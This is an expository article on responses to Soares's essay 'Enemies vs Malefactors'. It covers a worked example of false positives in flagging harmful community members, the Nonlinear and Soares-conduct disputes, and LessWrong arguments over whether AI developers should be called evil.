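Several commenters worried about how people would use the new vocabulary. One asked what policy changes Soares was advocating, and had trouble imagining how they would not turn into a witch hunt. Another thought that calling catastrophically incompetent people "maleficent" sounds malevolent. The word shares a Latin root with *maleficium*, the usual term for harmful magic in the European witch trials. Readers suggested "destructive", "harmful", "toxic" and "problematic" instead, but other readers found faults with most of these. Calling someone "toxic", for example, condemns them without specifying what they do or how it causes harm.

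The deeper worry of the critic of "maleficent" was that any label that immediately justifies action against someone becomes a weapon, and that people will fight over whom it covers. A commenter who replied conceded that the label might be too simple, since some situations call for more tolerance of false positives than others, but was more worried that people would miss Soares's message. The commenter argued that anyone who absorbed it should become more wary of witch hunts, because well-meaning people have started and joined so many of them. That is a good argument, but it depends on people applying the lesson to themselves, and by Soares's own account they are bad at noticing when their good intentions are leading them astray.

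The critic then proposed using many finer distinctions, so that a person's treatment wouldn't depend on a single word. Members can check and discuss a statement like "He has missed four deadlines and blamed a colleague each time", but "he is a malefactor" is too vague for that.

One commenter sarcastically congratulated Soares on a world where stereotypical and actual malefactors are exactly alike and nobody can game people's impressions of who is one, adding that any gaming would of course be unintentional. The commenter was using Soares's theory against his proposal. If people unconsciously adapt to avoid looking malicious, they can also adapt to avoid looking like malefactors, and perhaps to make their rivals look like malefactors. Soares would have to answer that a record of harm is harder to fake than sincerity. It probably is, but most members of a community know the record only through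 what others tell them.

Members may also disagree about what counts as harm. A commenter gave the example of abortion, which one side sees as killing babies, while the other sees banning it as a violation of women's rights over their own bodies. If a monstrous effect is enough to justify punishment, both sides have grounds for civil war. The person who replied accepted that, without shared ethical assumptions, conflict is the default and only social norms restrain it. Soares's approach therefore works best for harms that nearly everyone recognizes, such as theft.

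### An invented example of false positives

Soares admitted that he didn't know how to strengthen a community's defenses without hurting harmless people. A hypothetical example shows why this is difficult. Suppose a community has 1,000 members, including 50 malefactors. Each encounter with a malefactor has a 0.4 probability of leading to a complaint. Misunderstandings and grudges also lead to complaints about other members, with probability 0.1 per encounter. The organizers look at three encounters per member, and the complaints are independent.

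If the organizers flag only members with three complaints, they catch a malefactor with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, and flag anyone else with probability 0.1%. Less strict rules catch more malefactors but go wrong much more often:

| Complaints needed in three encounters | Malefactors flagged, of 50 | Others flagged, of 950 | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 39.2 | 257.5 | 13% |
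| At least two | 17.6 | 26.6 | 40% |
| Three | 3.2 | 0.95 | 77% |

When the strictest rule flags someone as a malefactor, it is right about three times in four, but it misses about 47 of the 50 malefactors. The loosest rule catches most of them but also flags more than a quarter of the harmless members. Organizers might reasonably use the loosest rule to decide whom to talk to and the strictest to decide whom to expel.

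The 77% figure assumes that complaints are independent. If they instead spread by rumor, so that two more people complain whenever the first encounter leads to a complaint, three complaints are no stronger evidence than one. The organizers would flag 20 malefactors and 95 other people, and only 17% of the flags would be correct, although each file would still contain three complaints. The commenter who proposed confronting people similarly noted that separate objections from many people are strong evidence against someone, unless they all share the same mistaken belief.

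Malefactors could also weaken the strict rule by gaming it. If they learned to halve their complaint rate to 0.2, the organizers would flag an average of 0.4 malefactors and, as before, 0.95 harmless members. Most of the few people the organizers expelled would be innocent.

### Reception

LessWrong's moderators marked the post as "curated", meaning they especially recommend it. The moderator who announced this had in some sense known the post's points for ten years, since first organizing communities, but had struggled to defend those communities against people who didn't look like threats. Sympathy for some of those people had made it harder to enforce boundaries. The moderator found the post's distinction useful but was not thrilled with the words "malefactor" and "maleficence", because they sound too much like "malicious".

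Davis thought it weird that anyone was presenting the idea to this audience as a new insight in 2023, and cited his own essay and Hoffman's *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling* as earlier versions. "Better late than never!" he added. Another reader replied that the same ideas are worth presenting in different ways, because a new version can reach people the earlier ones didn't.

Davis made his remark during LessWrong's review of 2023, a retrospective vote by users on that year's posts. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, users had written 6,264 posts that year and nominated 662 of them. The 408 voters ranked Soares's post 34th (number 33 in a list that starts at 0), within the top 50 that the site honors as the best of the year.

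## Use in community disputes and in arguments about AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Within a month of its publication, people were citing *Enemies vs Malefactors* in arguments about particular people and organizations. Most people who later argued about whether AI developers are evil did not mention it.

### Lightcone and Nonlinear

Habryka, whom Soares had credited with part of the idea, made the clearest use of the essay. His organization, Lightcone, had opened an office in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on extinction risk, EA and rationality, and announced the office's closure in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023). In the EA Forum discussion *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* (2023), a reader asked Habryka what he had against MacAskill as a public intellectual.

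Habryka answered that in eight years he had seen about a dozen cases in which MacAskill traded away the community's health or intellectual honesty for popularity and prestige. Someone who knew MacAskill objected that MacAskill often finds leadership stressful and seems to do it from a sense of duty. Habryka thought this was irrelevant, because people mostly pursue prestige when it seems useful, whether or not they enjoy it.

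Another reader told Habryka that he sounded as if he were calling MacAskill selfish, when he presumably believed MacAskill was well-intentioned. Habryka declined to say that MacAskill was, because he didn't know whether it was true and was trying not to rely on the concept of good intentions. He found it quite plausible that Bankman-Fried had been well-intentioned too, and didn't think this changed much about how the community should relate to him. He then quoted Soares's essay at length as the best resource he knew on the subject.

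A third commenter wanted to punish damaging behavior whether or not the person was open to change. This goes further than Soares, who was concerned with what a person is likely to do next, and someone open to change is less likely to repeat the behavior.

Habryka later talked to MacAskill and retracted some of what he had written, though he kept most of his criticism. The two agreed that staff had probably lied to both of them, and Habryka came to see MacAskill more as someone others had taken advantage of during the troubles at the Centre for Effective Altruism, where both had worked. The corrections concerned what MacAskill had done, not what he had intended. Habryka had got some of this wrong despite having worked under MacAskill, so a person's actions can be nearly as hard to establish as his motives.

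The same problem arose on a larger scale in the dispute over Nonlinear, a small EA organization that supports AI safety projects. In *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (2023), Ben Pace of Lightcone reported two former employees' accusations, which included poor pay and isolation, after investigating for 100 to 200 hours. Nonlinear replied in December that the claims were false, misleading or made normal things sound catastrophic, and published contracts, messages and other records. Commenters on both posts linked to Soares's essay.

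Nonlinear summed up Pace's theory as "2 EAs are Secretly Evil". By Soares's standard, Pace would not have had to show that they were evil. However, the two sides mostly disagreed about facts, such as whether an employee had been free to live apart from her employers, and setting intent aside does not settle those disagreements.

A comment under *Effective Aspersions* (2023) also links to Soares's essay. TracingWoodgrains, who wrote the post, doesn't cite Soares but makes a similar complaint about the investigators. Lightcone had spent six months collecting negative information, given Nonlinear one three-hour phone call to respond, and refused to delay publication to look at more evidence. He called the result "innocent, well-meaning, earnest harm" and wanted the community to declare a mistrial. Pace's sources feared reprisals, which gives an investigator some reason to hurry, but TracingWoodgrains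 answered that almost everyone who shares negative information has that fear.

TracingWoodgrains is right that good intentions don't excuse a careless investigation any more than they excuse a bad employer. Soares worried about harming innocent people but suggested no procedure for avoiding it, such as giving the accused time to produce documents.

### Complaints about Soares's own conduct

In October 2023, commenters on Thomas Kwa's account of doing research at MIRI discussed Soares's behavior as a manager and colleague. Several described bad experiences of working or talking with him. A LessWrong moderator moved their comments to a separate page, *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa's MIRI Research Experience* (2023).

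One commenter had suggested treating Soares as a fixed resource, because people's inconvenient traits are often linked to their valuable ones. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, replied that this attitude "allows community invasion by malefactors and other bad actors". He didn't link to Soares's essay, and may have meant "malefactors" in its ordinary sense. He also said nobody had to banish Soares or conclude that he had bad intent. Turner thought Soares should warn people about his style before talking to them, or else lose some of their regard in proportion to his rudeness.

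A contractor who worked in MIRI's office in 2017 and 2018 described angry reactions to small things such as lunch orders and missing bread. One of his tasks was inflating Soares's bicycle tires. After a tire went flat during a commute, he tried to explain that he was having trouble with the pump. Soares snapped "Learn!" and walked out. The operations team then let the contractor buy a pressure gauge. He wished someone had warned him before he took the job, and he wanted Soares's reputation to reflect his behavior, though he wasn't asking Soares to change his personality.

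Soares apologized and said the accounts were accurate but lacked context. For example, the operations staff had been asking for small tasks, and a flat tire on the road is dangerous. He didn't recall any ill will toward the contractor. He said he had improved somewhat with practice and now had far fewer people reporting to him, but didn't think he had solved the problem. The contractor worried that these calm replies would mislead readers about how Soares had come across at the time.

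The people involved largely agreed about what had happened, so this case is a better test of Soares's approach than the Nonlinear case. The contractor's request for a warning makes sense even if Soares never wished him any harm. A new employee needs to know how the boss is likely to react to a mistake much more than whether the boss means well.

Soares did not accept that he had broken the community's norms. He thought that people follow different norms of conversation, and that each side had violated rules the other considered basic. He thought his seniority gave him more responsibility for making conversations go well, so he apologized instead of criticizing the other person. Turner called this preposterous. He proposed to stop discussing norms and look at how people's conversations with Soares had gone. He argued that Soares had enough experience to predict that some people would be badly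 hurt.

Turner was judging Soares by a pattern of harm, as Soares had recommended. In his defense, Soares said that he had more recently spent a lot of time with Kwa and the rest of the team on Kwa's project, and couldn't recall getting frustrated with them in this way. Another commenter said that many extraordinarily productive people are unpleasant, and didn't want to lose their best work by trying to make them more pleasant. Turner replied that people already count a person's productivity in their overall opinion of him, and shouldn't count it again whenever he is rude.

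One reader urged MIRI to consider giving Soares a role with less power over others. A member of the research project replied that Soares had stepped down as executive director before the project ended. The change therefore can't have been a response to this public discussion.

### The firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Five days later, someone linked to Soares's essay in a comment under *Dialogue on the Claim* (2023), in which two LessWrong users debated whether the firing had reduced the risk that AI would wipe out humanity.

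One of them, John Wentworth, thought it had. He expected the people most eager to race ahead to follow Altman to Microsoft, where bureaucracy would slow them down. The other thought Altman might get past the bureaucracy and gain more resources with fewer restraints. He also feared that the board's handling of the affair would make governments and companies less willing to trust people who warn about AI.

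Neither argument depends on Altman being malicious. Both are predictions about harm, which Soares wanted communities to focus on, but such predictions can be wrong. Altman returned to OpenAI within days, and a note added 36 hours after the dialogue reads, "that model sure got downweighted quickly".

### Whether AI developers are evil

In the summer of 2025 Soares published a post on LessWrong urging people to speak more courageously about the danger from AI. Geoffrey Miller, who had written about wealth and corruption in the comments on the 2023 essay, replied with a call for moral courage as well. He wanted people to call AI developers evil, stigmatize and ostracize them, and later offer them redemption if they became whistleblowers. His comment started a long argument about the people who build AI.

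Miller reasoned that people judge other people rather than abstract risks. If someone says that an industry is endangering everyone's children but won't condemn anybody who works in it, the public will conclude that the speaker doesn't believe it. Miller also thought that a decade of friendly persuasion had failed, and that one of its failures was sending well-meaning people to work inside the companies.

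His case depends partly on the developers' state of mind. He says that their chief executives have acknowledged the risk of extinction, that most developers know the arguments, and that high salaries help them ignore their qualms. He doesn't claim that they want people to die. In the terms of the Model Penal Code, he is accusing them of recklessness.

Pace agreed with much of this. He wrote that most people at the big AI companies are contributing to the worst atrocity in history and are morally responsible for it. He thought it would probably be reasonable for a body like the United Nations to try to prosecute and imprison nearly all of them. But he didn't believe most of them are evil. By an evil person he meant someone who would reliably do terrible things in many situations, and he suspected that many AI developers would behave well almost anywhere else. He also pointed out that wrongly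 calling someone evil pushes others to shun them, and that admitting the mistake later doesn't undo this.

Pace's idea of evil is close to Soares's "maleficence", since both concern what a person is disposed to do. Pace gave Bankman-Fried as an example of someone who might be evil, because he expected Bankman-Fried to keep doing enormous damage if released. On this view, a developer could take part in an atrocity without being especially dangerous in any other job. The right response would be to stop the work, and there would be less reason to worry about the person afterwards.

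Another commenter made the same distinction with a story from the Talmud. Rabbi Meir prays for some hooligans in his neighborhood to die, and his wife Berurya tells him to pray for an end to their sins instead. The commenter was willing to tell a developer "the work you're doing is evil", but thought calling the developer himself evil would make it harder for him to change his mind gradually. The commenter would call people evil only if they endorsed the death of humanity after reflection. Such people would come close to being enemies in Soares's sense.

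An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable thought that most people at AI companies ranged from unremarkable people with a vague story about doing good to deeply principled people. He said there would be much less to fear if only evil people could end the world. He believed his own work reduced the risk of extinction overall, but put the chance that it was a horrible mistake at 25%.

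Whether he should quit depends on how much harm his work would do if he is wrong, as well as on the 25% chance that he is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that his work has a 75% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 4 percentage points and a 25% chance of raising it by 12. The average effect is then zero. If the damage in the bad case is any larger, he should leave, however sincere he is.

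He accepted that negligence or willful ignorance might be the main moral failing of many people in his industry, but thought most people in their position would share it. A critic replied that most people don't take jobs with so much power over others, and that someone who works hard for a company that turns out to be a scam still bears some responsibility for cleaning up. This argument is about liability, so it applies even if the employee never suspected anything.

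Expected harm also depends on whose lives count. Habryka argued that someone who cared only about people alive today would have a much weaker case for slowing AI down, because about half of them will die within 30 years anyway and advanced AI might extend their lives. He rejected that view, pointing out that accepting a 1% risk of extinction every year in exchange for faster progress would more likely than not end humanity within a century (a total risk of about 63%). Another participant thought that a delay of about ten years could make sense even for people who ignored future generations. So a developer might disagree with Habryka because they have different values, not because they are deceiving themselves about the danger.

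Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, was one of the people Miller wanted to stigmatize. Barak doubted the stigma would work, and said the thread didn't make him want to talk to people with such views. He was especially angry about comparisons with Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps. Much of Barak's extended family was killed in the Holocaust, and he objected that Eichmann had directed the killing of millions "in the real world", not in a hypothetical future.

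Eichmann had come up because the participants were discussing what makes a person evil. But one of them had also quoted a phrase about careerism without moral evaluation and hinted that it sounded familiar. When challenged, he said it described many people at AI companies. Pace thought hinting at such a comparison was worse than making it openly, because the people it is aimed at can't easily answer a hint.

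Barak's objection also shows a weakness in the analogy with Soares's malefactors. A malefactor has already done damage that other people can examine, whereas the extinction Miller fears hasn't happened and would leave nobody to examine it. Critics of AI companies therefore have to rely on a forecast, which the people they accuse can sincerely reject. Waiting for more evidence is a bad option if the forecast is right, but that isn't evidence for the forecast.

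The Anthropic employee suggested condemning things that companies and their staff have already done, such as breaking commitments or making cowardly statements to win favor. This gives people a record to judge by, but mostly a record of dishonesty, and a company could keep all its promises and still build something lethal.

### Whether stigma works

Other commenters asked instead what condemning the developers would achieve. One argued that stigma works only on a captive audience, and that vegans who call people murderers persuade fewer of them than friendly vegans do. He thought regulation was more promising. Miller replied that campaigners against slavery and landmines had relied on moral stigma, and that police and soldiers won't enforce rules against powerful people unless they believe the rules are righteous.

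These examples persuaded the critic to change his answer from no to "it's complicated". He still thought calling people evil works only once most of the public agrees, because before then it forces onlookers to decide which side is the villain. He suggested criticizing chief executives instead of researchers. Miller answered that most people are already worried about AI but don't realize they are in the majority. Another commenter added that condemning AI developers doesn't insult the general public, whereas calling meat murder accuses nearly everybody.

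These arguments would matter even if everyone agreed about the developers' motives. But nobody supported them with more than historical comparisons, and the successful campaigns Miller listed also had laws, money and political allies behind them, so it is hard to tell how much the stigma contributed.

Soares stepped in to moderate the discussion. He considered it on topic to ask whether someone who believes AI development is evil, but avoids saying so out of social discomfort, lacks courage. He considered it a tangent to ask whether a person counts as evil for contributing to a project that may do great harm in the future, perhaps while trying to make it less bad. He thought people who asked "Are people working at AI companies evil?" were sliding into what he called the "controversy attractor", and he encouraged people to resist it.

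This fits his 2023 advice to treat arguments about malice as recreation. It also allows very harsh criticism, because someone can say that a company is likely to kill everyone without taking a position on its employees' intentions.

### Alfour on companies as enemies

By January 2026 Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, had defined "enemy" differently from Soares. In *How to think about enemies*, he uses the word for groups with lasting, conflicting interests who should expect to work against each other, even if neither is evil or stupid. His example is Greenpeace, which he considers the enemy of anyone who wants to fight climate change with nuclear power. Soares reserves the word for people who consciously mean harm, so a well-meaning Greenpeace campaigner could be an enemy under Alfour's definition but not under Soares's. Alfour doesn't link to Soares's essay.

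In the comments, Alfour applied this to companies racing to build AI more capable than people. He complained that the LessWrong community had supported DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic even though it feared their work could cause human extinction. For instance, Yudkowsky had introduced DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. The safety researcher Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI on training models with human feedback, a technique that later helped produce ChatGPT.

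One reader replied that most people on LessWrong considered the companies' work on more capable AI a disaster, and linked to an older discussion of OpenAI as evidence. Alfour pointed out that the most popular answer in that discussion recommended working at OpenAI. In the next most popular answer, Pace had worried that OpenAI was speeding things up, but had also been very happy about much of its safety work. The reader called this a mixed stance and added that advising someone to take a job at a company is different from endorsing it.

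Alfour's complaint was about what people had done, not how they felt. He argued that anyone who had thought of OpenAI as an enemy would have expected it to use all its research, including its safety research, to make its models more capable. This prediction doesn't depend on anyone at OpenAI being malicious. Soares likewise asks what a person is likely to do next.

Commenters also objected that "enemy" suggests hostility, and preferred "opponent" or "adversary". Others thought Alfour should have given more evidence before attacking a real organization. He called this a selective demand for rigor that makes people too positive about others. One of them replied that a community's criticism is probably more effective when its standards are stricter, and that Alfour could have been twice as harsh if he had supported his claims.

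Members of a forum can decline to work for an AI company, stop recommending its jobs, and refuse to introduce its founders to investors, though they can't expel it from the industry. Alfour complained about people giving companies these kinds of help. The drawback of withholding it is that a company may then hire people who worry less about safety.

*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* warns of a different risk. It argues that encouraging people to see each other as enemies over AI could lead to conflict, which could itself end in catastrophe. Alfour tries to avoid this by telling people to stay polite toward their enemies and keep negotiating with them. But he admits it is hard to stay on friendly terms with someone who keeps trying to undermine you.
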